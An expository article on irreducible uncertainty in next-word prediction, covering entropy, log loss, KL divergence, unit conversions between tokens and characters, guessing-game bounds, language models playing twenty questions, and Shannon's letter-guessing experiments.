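# Irreducible uncertainty in next-word prediction: entropy, calibration and guessing games

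## How is uncertainty about the next word measured?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by taking the words written so far and giving a probability to everything that could come next. Irreducible uncertainty is what remains when that prediction is as good as it can be. Several words can follow almost any passage, so even a predictor with the exact probability of each one would often fail to guess the one the writer chose.

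*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the mathematics of next-word prediction to Andrey Markov. In 1913 he sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and calculated how well one or two letters predicted whether the next would be a vowel or a consonant. Around 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how unpredictable English is, partly by having people guess hidden text. Speech-recognition researchers at IBM later introduced the terms "language model" and "perplexity". Today's chatbots begin as language models trained on very large bodies of text, and researchers still evaluate them with measures that come from this work.

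### Tokens, contexts and probabilities

Modern models usually work in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A program called the tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) report in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that its tokens average 4.79 characters on ordinary web text. The model uses the text it has already seen, called the context, to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1.

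Some contexts nearly determine the next word, while others allow several. After "The capital of France is the city of", nearly all the probability belongs on "Paris". After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "blue", "green" and "clear" are all reasonable, but "refrigerator" is not. Their counts from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley show the same contrast. The word "want" occurs 927 times, and the next word is "to" 66% of the time. The word after "to" varies much more. It is "eat" 28% of the time, "spend" 9% of the time, and one of many other words the rest of the time.

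The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. This product becomes tiny within a few sentences. That is one practical reason to use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprisal is also a code length, since the best possible code for storing the text uses about that many binary digits for the token.

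Suppose that only four words can follow the Walden sentence, with true probabilities of 0.5 for "blue", 0.25 for "green" and 0.125 each for "clear" and "still". A true probability of 0.5 means that in an endless supply of texts with this context, half would continue with "blue". No one can check this by counting. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones. The true distribution is therefore an idealisation, but the rest of the theory depends on it.

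| Next word | True probability | Surprisal under the truth | Probability from an even-handed model | Surprisal under that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| green | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| clear | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| still | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.25 | 2 bits |

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution under its own probabilities:

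$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

For the four words this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, use the same probabilities and show that 1.75 is also the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine which option occurred. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and largest when all options are equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of options, which is 2 bits for four options and 16.6 bits for OLMo's vocabulary.

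Perplexity turns entropy back into a number of options:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H}$$

The perplexity here is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. On average, a reader is as uncertain about which of the four words comes next as if there were 3.4 equally likely words.

### What a wrong distribution costs

Entropy belongs to the true distribution *p*. A model has a distribution of its own, *q*, and researchers score it by the surprisal that *q* gives to whatever the writer actually wrote. The average of these surprisals is the log loss, or cross-entropy:

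$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$$

Log loss is the average of the surprisals under *q*, weighted by *p* because *p* gives the probabilities with which the words actually occur. The model in the table that gives every word a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits for each word, so its log loss is 2 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.75 bits.

The difference of 0.25 bits is the KL divergence (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), and a line of algebra shows where it comes from. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of *p* inside the sum gives

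$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

or, in words, log loss = entropy + KL divergence. In the example the second term is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × (−1) + 0.125 × (−1) = 0.25 bits. The model could save that quarter of a bit by adopting better probabilities. The other 1.75 bits it would pay in any case.

That last claim needs a proof, since some clever choice of *q* might conceivably bring the total below the entropy. It cannot, because the KL divergence is never negative. The proof in Cover and Thomas rests on the shape of the logarithm, which bends downwards, so that the average of some logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

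$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \log_2\sum_x p(x)\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \log_2\sum_x q(x) \le \log_2 1 = 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only when *q* equals *p* everywhere. The algebra relies on the fact that a model's probabilities must add up to 1. The model can therefore raise the probability of one word only by lowering the probability of others.

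The guarantee holds on average but can fail on any single word. When the writer puts "clear" or "still", which happens a quarter of the time, the surprisal is 2 bits under the even-handed model and 3 bits under the true distribution, so the worse model does better by 1 bit. When the word is "blue", which happens half the time, the true distribution does better by 1 bit, and on "green" the two tie. On average, the true distribution is better by 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 bits, the same difference as before.

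Overconfidence is much more expensive than even-handedness. Take a model that puts 0.97 on "blue" and 0.01 on each of the other words. It has picked the right favourite, yet its log loss is 3.34 bits, because half the time it pays 6.6 bits for a word it had nearly ruled out. Had it given one of those words a probability of zero, its log loss would be infinite. KL divergence is lopsided, too: it generally changes when *p* and *q* trade places, so it is a cost and not a true distance. (In the four-word example both directions happen to give 0.25.)

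The overconfident model also shows why one should distinguish a model's own entropy from its log loss. The entropy of its distribution, which is how uncertain it appears from its output, is only 0.24 bits, but its log loss is almost fourteen times that. Scheibner and colleagues measured both for four real models on web text. With long contexts, average entropy and average log loss agreed closely for three of the models, but for the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was lower than the loss. Agreement is a good sign but a weak one, because a model that ignored the context and always reported each token's overall frequency would show it too.

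For real text no one has *p*, so no one can compute the two terms separately. What researchers can compute is the log loss, by running a model over a long text it has not seen before and averaging the surprisals:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Because the divergence cannot be negative, every such figure is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, and a better model gives a tighter bound. Jurafsky and Martin built three simple models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored them all on the same 1.5 million other words from the newspaper. The models differed mainly in how much context they used. The one that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962, or 9.9 bits per word. The one that also used the preceding word had a perplexity of 170 (7.4 bits), and the one that used the two preceding words had a perplexity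 of 109 (6.8 bits).

### More context, less uncertainty on average

Conditional entropy puts context into the definition. Write *X* for the context and *Y* for the next token. Each context *x* leaves a distribution over next tokens with an entropy of its own, and the conditional entropy averages these according to how often each context occurs:

$$H(Y\mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y\mid X=x)$$

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write a language model's log loss as the conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) plus the KL divergence averaged over contexts. The conditional entropy is the irreducible loss, which is the log loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the same context.

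More context cannot raise the conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*), because a predictor can always ignore the extra context. A predictor that ignores all context and uses the overall probabilities of the next token has an average log loss of *H*(*Y*), the entropy without context. The best possible use of the context gives an average log loss of *H*(*Y*|*X*), which cannot be higher, so *H*(*Y*|*X*) ≤ *H*(*Y*). The two are equal only when the next token is independent of the context.

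Cover and Thomas have a worked case that fits the four words. Let the sentence before the Walden one be any of four, all equally likely:

| Earlier sentence | blue | green | clear | still | Entropy of the next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 bits |
| second | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 bits |
| third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| fourth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

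Averaged over the rows, the four words keep their old probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so a reader who has not seen the earlier sentence still has 1.75 bits of uncertainty. A reader who has seen it has 1.375 bits on average, but if it was the third sentence, the uncertainty rises to 2 bits. Cover and Thomas compare this to a trial, where a particular piece of evidence may increase uncertainty even though evidence reduces it on average. In another of their examples, the uncertainty starts at 0.544 bits. An observation that occurs a quarter of the time raises it to 1 bit, but the average over all observations falls to 0.25 bits.

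If every extra stretch of context lowers the average uncertainty or leaves it alone, one can ask where the process ends. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), wrote $F_N$ for the conditional entropy of the next letter when the preceding *N* − 1 letters are known, and worked out the first few values from printed frequency tables. With 26 letters, all equally likely, the figure is 4.70 bits per letter. Using the actual frequencies of letters brings it down to 4.14. Knowing one preceding letter brings it to 3.56, and knowing two to about 3.3, a value Shannon trusted less because the table of three-letter groups left out those that run across two words. The sequence never rises, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must settle somewhere. The place where it settles is the entropy rate:

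$$H = \lim_{N\to\infty} F_N$$

An equivalent definition divides the entropy of a block of *n* symbols by *n* and takes the limit as *n* grows. The two are equivalent because the block's entropy is the sum of the conditional entropies of its symbols, and in a long enough block almost all the symbols follow a long context.

Both definitions assume that the source is stationary, meaning its probabilities are the same at every point in the text. Averaging over one long sample, as the log loss does, also requires that sample to be typical of the source. Jurafsky and Martin note that natural language is not stationary, since the next word can depend on things arbitrarily far back and on when the text was written. "The entropy of English" is therefore a useful simplification. An estimate of it applies to a particular kind of text, and should ideally be reported with the length of context used.

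### Bits, nats, tokens and characters

Published losses come in several units, which causes most of the confusion in comparing them. Machine-learning software generally uses natural logarithms, which give losses in nats rather than bits. Dividing nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits, so the four-word entropy of 1.75 bits is 1.21 nats. Perplexity is the same whether it is computed as *e* raised to the loss in nats or 2 raised to the loss in bits.

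Getting from tokens to characters takes a second division. The total number of bits that a model spends on a text is one quantity, however one chooses to share it out. *From Characters to Tokens* (2025) puts this as an identity: tokens times bits per token equals bytes times bits per byte, a byte being the computer's unit of storage and, in plain English text, the same as one character. *Byte Language Models* (2026) combines the two conversions in a single formula:

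$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2}$$

A loss of 2.5 nats per token is 3.61 bits per token, or 0.75 bits per character if the tokeniser averages 4.79 characters per token. Shannon made the same kind of conversion by hand, dividing 11.82 bits per word by an average word length of 4.5 letters to get 2.62 bits per letter. Counting the space as a letter lowered the result to 2.14, because the same 11.82 bits were divided by a larger number of symbols.

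Per-token losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits a passage into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 4 bits per token, while another's splits it into 200 longer tokens, with an average loss of 4.8 bits. The second model has the higher loss per token, but it predicted the passage better because its total loss is 960 bits, compared with 1,000 for the first.

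A comparison in *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) shows how large the distortion can be. A new tokeniser cut test perplexity from 323.71 to 283.85, a drop of 12.31%, but bits per character fell by only 0.93%. Part of the discrepancy arises because perplexity is an exponential scale, and in bits per token the improvement is about 2.3%. Much of the rest arises because the new tokeniser split the same text into more tokens, about 1.5% more on the validation set, so each token carried slightly less information.

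Bits per byte has its own weakness, which is that the score depends partly on the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tested the measure on models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. Such a model's loss per token is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so the smallest vocabulary scores best. Per byte, these models would all score the same if the measure were neutral, but on English web text the best score comes at a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenisers with equal vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any learning. This is a serious problem for anyone ranking models across tokenisers. It matters much less when bits per byte is used to measure text, because the model and tokeniser together still encoded the passage in that many bits, and the average over enough text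 remains an upper bound on its entropy.

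## What does entropy say about winning a guessing game?

Suppose that the next word has an entropy of 2 bits. That is not enough to work out how often a player's best guess will be right. Compare an even distribution, in which four options have a probability of 25% each, with a lopsided one, in which a favourite has 75% and 27 other options share the remaining 25% equally. Every option in the even distribution has a surprisal of 2 bits. In the lopsided one the favourite has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and each of the others 6.755 bits, and the average is again exactly 2 bits. Here is how a perfect player fares with each of them in four different games:

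| Game | Even distribution | Lopsided distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One guess: chance of being right | 25% | 75% |
| Repeated guesses: average number needed | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Yes/no questions: average number needed | 2 | 2.2 |
| Bets at 28 times the stake: long-run growth per bet | 7-fold | 7-fold |

The lopsided distribution is much easier for a player with one guess but much harder for a player who must keep guessing until they are right. Entropy determines exactly how fast the bettor's money grows, and it determines the number of yes/no questions to within one, but it only sets limits for the two games of direct guessing.

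### One guess

A player with a single guess does best by naming the most likely option, and the chance of being right is that option's probability. This probability is at least $2^{-H}$, because the entropy $H$ is the average surprisal, and the most likely option has the lowest surprisal, which can't exceed the average. At 2 bits, the best guess is therefore right at least 25% of the time, and exactly 25% when there are four equally likely options.

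The limit on the other side is Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s. If there are *M* options and the best guess is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$H \le h(P_e) + P_e\log_2(M-1)$$

where $h(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event that happens with probability $P_e$ and otherwise doesn't. To see why, imagine that someone reveals the answer in two steps. The first step is whether the guess was right, which carries $h(P_e)$ bits. If it was wrong, the second step is which of the other *M* − 1 options was correct, and that carries at most $\log_2(M-1)$ bits. Together the two steps must account for all of the entropy.

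With 28 options and 2 bits of entropy, the inequality gives a minimum error rate of 25%, which is exactly the error rate of the lopsided distribution. Feder and Merhav (1994) proved an equally sharp limit in the opposite direction in *Relations between entropy and error probability*, so the best and worst cases are both known for every entropy. The range between them can be wide. For a vocabulary the size of OLMo's, the best guess at 2 bits of entropy could be right anywhere from 25% to 91% of the time.

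### Guessing until right

A codebreaker trying out keys one at a time plays a different game, in which what matters is the number of guesses, *G*. The best order is again from the likeliest option to the least likely. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that for entropies of at least 2 bits the average number of guesses obeys

$$E[G] \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\,2^{H} + 1$$

The proof finds the largest entropy a distribution can have if it takes *A* guesses on average. The distribution with the most entropy is geometric, meaning that each option is a fixed fraction as likely as the option before it. If a geometric distribution has at least 2 bits of entropy, its entropy is at most $\log_2(A-1)+2$. Every other distribution with the same average has less entropy, so rearranging gives the bound. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the bound exactly, with 2 bits of entropy and an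 average of 2 guesses.

Massey's lower bound on the average number of guesses is loose at higher entropies. An inequality in *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) implies that the average exceeds $2^H/e + 1/2$ for an entropy of $H$ bits. At 10 bits, this is more than 377 guesses, while Massey's formula gives 257.

Massey also showed that entropy sets no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses. The lopsided distribution belongs to a family that he constructed for this purpose. Another member has 1,000 options, with a favourite at 99.3% and 999 others that share the remaining 0.7%. Its entropy is only 0.13 bits, yet the average is still 4.5 guesses, because the player needs about 500 guesses when the favourite is wrong. With more options and a likelier favourite, the entropy can be made as close to zero as one likes while the average stays the same. A password with low entropy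 will therefore usually be found quickly, but the average number of guesses can still be high.

Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, found a quantity that tracks the number of guesses better. For the plain average, his result gives the left-hand side of

$$\frac{\left(\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)}\right)^2}{1+\ln M} \;\le\; E[G] \;\le\; \left(\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)}\right)^2$$

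The right-hand side follows from a counting argument. The place of an option *x* in the guessing order is at most the number of options at least as likely as *x*, including *x* itself. For each such option *y*, the ratio $\sqrt{p(y)/p(x)}$ is at least 1, so the sum of the ratios over all *y* is at least the place of *x*. Averaging this sum over *x* gives the squared sum.

The logarithm of the squared sum is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2. Alfréd Rényi's family of entropies includes Shannon's, which has order 1. Higher orders give more weight to likely options, and lower orders give more weight to unlikely ones. Here the square roots add that weight, since each of the 27 unlikely options has a probability of 0.009 but a square root of 0.096. The squared sum is 4 for the even distribution and 12 for the lopsided one, or 2 bits against 3.58, so this measure does distinguish the two games. As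 the order goes to infinity, only the favourite counts, which gives the measure for a player with one guess.

Shannon's entropy does describe the average logarithm of the number of guesses, because taking the logarithm gives much less weight to the rare long searches. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012) proves that as passwords get longer, this average divided by the password's length approaches the entropy per letter.

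### Yes/no questions

Questions such as "Is it one of these four?" can eliminate many options at once. A series of yes/no answers is a code, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and no code can have an average length below the entropy, *H*. There is always a strategy in which the number of questions for each option is its surprisal, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one question, so the best strategy averages at least *H* questions and less than *H* + 1.

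David Huffman's coding method finds that strategy. It joins the two least likely options into a group, treats the group as a single option with their combined probability, and repeats until everything is in one group. The guesser then undoes the joins in reverse order, asking each time which of the two joined parts contains the answer. For the lopsided distribution, the first question is "Is it the favourite?", and the answer is yes three times in four. Otherwise 27 equally likely options remain, which take 4.81 further questions on average, so the overall average is 1 + 0.25 × 4.81 = 2.2 questions.

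Huffman's questions can be awkward, such as "Is it 3, 8 or 11?" According to *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016), a player identifying a number can keep the average number of questions within *H* + 1 by asking only "Is it less than *c*?" and "Is it *c*?"

In the parlour game, the guesser has to name the object and hear "yes", while Huffman's strategy may end with a "no" that leaves only one possibility. Gill and Wu (2010), in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes*, proved that the average number of questions still lies between *H* and *H* + 1. The best strategy can change, though. With four objects, naming them one by one from most to least likely is never worse than first splitting them into two pairs. For probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, naming takes 2.3 questions on average and splitting takes 2.4.

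### Bets, and why the scoring rule matters

John Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, connected entropy to money. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who divides all his capital among the possible outcomes, collects on the one that occurs, and bets again. Capital multiplies from one bet to the next, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. If each of *M* outcomes pays *M* times the stake and the gambler puts a fraction *q*(*x*) of his capital on outcome *x*, the growth in doublings per bet is

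$$\sum_x p(x)\log_2\big(M\,q(x)\big) = \log_2 M - L(q)$$

where *L*(*q*) is the log loss. The best stakes are therefore the true probabilities, and the best growth is $\log_2 M - H$. Every extra bit of entropy costs the gambler one doubling per bet. With 28 outcomes the two example distributions both give 4.81 − 2 = 2.81 doublings, which is the 7-fold growth in the table. (Thomas Cover and Roger King later used bets of this kind to measure how well people predict English.) A tip about the result raises the growth, when the odds are fair, by exactly the amount by which it lowers the entropy on average.

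Kelly also found that when the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should ignore the posted odds in dividing his stakes, and that any departure from fair odds helps him.

Kelly's rule maximises the long-run growth rate of capital, not expected winnings. Take an even-money bet that wins 75% of the time. Staking everything multiplies expected capital by 1.5 per bet, or about 3,300-fold over 20 bets, but the gambler has a 99.7% chance of being broke by then. Kelly's rule is to stake half, which gives typical growth of about 14% per bet, or nearly 14-fold over 20. Kelly also considered a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, and he will eventually get ahead of anyone who spreads the money.

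Anyone who predicts words faces the same choice. If the score is the number of hits, as in an exam that counts only right answers, the player should name the favourite every time. In the lopsided distribution that gives 75%, while choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities gives only 56%. Counting hits also ignores the other probabilities. Suppose three forecasters give the favourite 10%, 75% and 99%, and each divides the rest equally among the other 27 options. They all name the same favourite, so each scores 75%. Their log losses are 3.72, 2 and 2.86 bits, so a game scored by log loss rewards reporting the whole distribution correctly.

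### Language models playing twenty questions

A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so twenty of them can separate at most $2^{20}$ objects, or 1,048,576. How close a guesser comes to that depends on the questions. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, use the standard measure, expected information gain, which one can write as

$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer}\mid\text{object})$$

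The second term is zero when the object determines the answer. In that case, the gain is largest for a question that splits the remaining probability in half, and small for a question that is unlikely to get a yes. With 40 equally likely cities, asking about a single one gains 0.17 bits on average. The second term reduces the gain from a question like "Is it cute?", because even someone who knows the object could answer either way.

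Always choosing the question with the highest immediate information gain is a good rule but not a perfect one. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) prove in *Game of Thought* that if any question is allowed and there are $2^k$ equally likely objects, even splits are optimal and take exactly *k* questions. When only some questions are available, a less informative question may be the better choice because it makes a much better one possible next.

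An opponent who picks the object to make the game long complicates matters further. Cui and colleagues give an example with three objects and three permitted questions, each of which singles out one object. If the guesser always starts with the same question, the opponent can force a second one every time. A guesser who picks the first question at random needs only 5/3 questions on average.

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured how close language models come to the ideal. One model asked questions to identify a secret city from the world's 40 most populous, an initial uncertainty of 5.32 bits. A second model answered, and a third removed the cities each answer ruled out. Each guessing model played 120 games with the list of remaining cities in view and 120 without it, with up to 30 questions per game. Some of the guessing models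 reasoned in writing before each question.

| Guesser | Written reasoning | Average questions, list visible | Average questions, list hidden | Games won, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | yes | 7.12 | 14.88 | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | no | 7.95 | 29.13 | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | yes | 8.86 | 15.82 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 16.02 | 29.60 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 9.33 | 18.65 | 81% |

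Perfect play would take 5.4 questions on average to isolate the city and, by Gill and Wu's argument, at most half a question more to name it. When it could see the list, the best model was therefore a little over one question from perfect and gained 0.78 bits per question, compared with only 0.42 without the list. Part of that drop arises because the gain is measured over just the 40 cities in play. A guesser who doesn't know about that limit may ask a question that divides the world's cities well but these 40 badly.

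The 8% for Qwen3 8B without reasoning has a different cause. By the end of its games, the answers had supplied an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which should leave little doubt about the city, but the model still hardly ever named it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, isolated this kind of failure in games about animals, places, food and everyday objects. Some models whose questions had similar expected gains differed substantially in how often they found the object. When the researchers gave several models the same finished dialogue and asked each for the answer, the stronger models were right more often, so drawing the right conclusion is evidently a separate skill from asking good questions.

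In the same experiments, early questions removed most of the uncertainty, but progress then slowed because the models were poor at telling apart the few similar candidates that remained. Later questions also tended to be borderline, with no clear yes or no answer. In *GuessingGame* (2025), where guessers could ask open-ended questions, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain per question was associated with a 43% shorter expected game.

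Models do much worse when the secret can be almost any word. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) tested guessers on 433 secret words without giving them a list of candidates. Within twenty questions, DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion parameters, found the word 14% of the time, and Qwen3 235B 9%. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is more than the number of words anyone would choose, so the question limit can hardly be the obstacle.

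Auzina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that initially succeeded 13% of the time. After each answer, they rewarded the model according to how much the log probability it assigned to the correct word had risen, which equals the drop in that word's surprisal. Its success rate rose to 34%, compared with 24% for training that rewarded mainly the final result.

A program can also choose among a model's questions without changing the model. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), the model proposes five questions and the program asks the one with the highest estimated gain. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model judges which objects are likely and what the answer would be for each. Kriz and colleagues tried a related method on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, and found only modest improvements, with each game taking about 40 minutes.

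They did better by training Gemma with expected gain as the reward. They calculated the gain over a fixed list of 200 animals, using GPT-5 to judge the answer to each question for each animal. The trained model, reasoning before each question, solved more games than the untrained one with animals, and also with plants, celebrities and countries, which were not in its training. Without this training, reasoning lowered the solve rate in all four categories. Pedrozo and colleagues saw the reverse in Qwen3, so whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the model.

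The choice of list also mattered. When Kriz and colleagues calculated the gains over 100 mammals, "Is it a mammal?" had almost no gain, since the answer was always yes. The resulting model was worse than the untrained one at finding other animals, and worse at finding mammals than a model trained on 100 animals of all kinds.

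## How well do people guess the next letter or word?

Anyone fluent in English knows a lot about which letters and words tend to follow others, even if they cannot state the probabilities. Shannon's frequency tables covered groups of at most three letters, but a reader can use a whole sentence or more to predict the next letter. Shannon therefore devoted the rest of his 1951 paper to games in which people guess a text one letter at a time.

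### Shannon's two games

In the simpler game, the player guesses an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with all the earlier text in view. Each guess is one of 27 characters, the 26 letters and the space. If it is wrong, the experimenter reveals the right character before the player continues. In Shannon's example, a 129-character description of a dimly lit room, the player guessed 89 characters correctly, or 69%. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could still continue in several ways.

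Shannon wrote the result as a row with a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each wrong one. The row contains the same information as the passage, though it appears to contain much less. To show this, he imagined that the player has an identical twin, who always makes the same guess in the same situation. The twin receives only the row and guesses the first character. A dash confirms the guess and a letter corrects it, so the twin now knows the first character and can guess the second just as the player did. By repeating this to the end, the twin recovers the passage. Two identical copies of any prediction device could replace the twins.

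In the other game, the player keeps guessing each character until it is right, and the experimenter writes down how many guesses it took. Shannon's example has 102 characters and is about a friend who discovers that motorcycles have no reverse gear. The player needed one guess for 79 of them, two for 8, three for 3, and more than five for 8. In "motorcycle", the M took seven guesses and the first C took four, but the player got every other letter on the first try. The V in "reverse" took 17. The twin can also recover the text from these numbers, by using his fourth guess wherever there is a 4, for example. Shannon considered the scores typical of a good player with ordinary literary English, and found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder.

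To measure the effect of context, Shannon took 100 random samples of 15 letters each from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The player, apparently his wife, Mary, guessed each sample letter by letter from its beginning, which gave 100 results for every context length up to 14 letters. She could use a dictionary and tables of common letters, letter groups and words. For contexts of zero and one letter, Shannon instead calculated a perfect player's scores from the tables. In a separate test, the player saw 100 letters of context.

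Shannon also tried the game backwards, with the player guessing the letter before the visible ones. This felt much harder, but the player guessed 66 letters correctly on the first try, compared with 70 going forwards. In theory the two directions are equally uncertain, because the conditional entropy is the entropy of blocks of *N* letters minus the entropy of blocks of *N* − 1 letters, and neither depends on the direction of reading.

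### From guess counts to entropy

Let $q_i$ be the fraction of letters that took exactly *i* guesses. Shannon proved that the entropy of the next letter, $F_N$, lies between two quantities that depend only on these fractions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F_N \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

The upper bound follows from the twin argument. Given the preceding letters, the next letter and its guess number determine each other, so they are equally uncertain. Ignoring the preceding letters can only increase that uncertainty, and the right-hand side is the entropy of the guess numbers without any context. The bound holds even if the player guesses poorly, though poor guessing makes it looser.

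The lower bound assumes an ideal player, who always guesses from the most likely letter to the least likely. If we draw the probabilities in one context as a row of bars from tallest to shortest and cut the drawing into horizontal slices, each slice covers the first *i* bars for some *i*. It represents *i* equally likely letters, so its entropy is $\log_2 i$. Telling someone which slice the letter belongs to can't raise their average uncertainty, so the average entropy of the slices is at most the entropy of the letter. Across all contexts, the slices of width *i* have a total probability of $i(q_i-q_{i+1})$, which gives the left-hand side.

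Suppose that players need one guess 80% of the time, two guesses 10% of the time and three guesses the remaining 10%. The upper bound is

$$0.8\times0.322+0.1\times3.322+0.1\times3.322=0.92\text{ bits}$$

For the lower bound, the slices of width 1 have a total probability of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and an entropy of zero. There are no slices of width 2, and the slices of width 3 have a probability of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the bound is 0.3 × 1.585 = 0.48 bits.

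Two very different texts could produce these counts. In one, every context leaves three possible letters with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. In the other, 70% of the letters are certain, and each of the remaining 30% is equally likely to be any of three letters. An ideal player's first guess is again right 80% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3), but the entropy is only 0.48 bits.

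Here are some of Shannon's results for the biography, in bits per letter:

| Letters of context | Right on first guess | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 48% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The famous estimate that English has about one bit of entropy per letter comes from the last row. Shannon warned that the samples were small, and this shows in the table, where both bounds rise sharply between five and six letters even though he had proved that neither can rise with more context. He also acknowledged that people are not ideal players, but rough calculations convinced him that this mattered less than the gap between the lower bound and the true entropy. The two are equal only if the possible letters in every context are equally likely.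 Still, 0.6 is not a guaranteed minimum, because a player who misses letters that an ideal player would get makes both bounds too high.

### Where the truth lies between the bounds

In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had a text compression program play the game. The program used the last five characters to assign a probability to every possible next character. Ranking the characters by probability shows how many guesses the program would have needed, and Shannon's bounds can be calculated from those counts alone. The program's log loss can also be calculated from its probabilities, so one can see where it falls between the bounds.

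On the first 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 2.01 and 3.13 bits, and the log loss was 3.03, or 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. On the whole novel, which gave the program more text to learn from, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45, and the log loss was 2.06, or 63% of the way. This percentage also fell with longer contexts. On *Alice in Wonderland*, it was 86% with one character of context and 66% with five.

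Better prediction probably has this effect because it widens the differences in how predictable letters are. Schürmann and Grassberger (2007), in *The predictability of letters in written english*, found that the average entropy of a letter deep inside a word is four to five times smaller than that of the first letter. With a good predictor, some letters are nearly certain and others remain quite uncertain, as in the second of the two imaginary texts, where the lower bound is exact.

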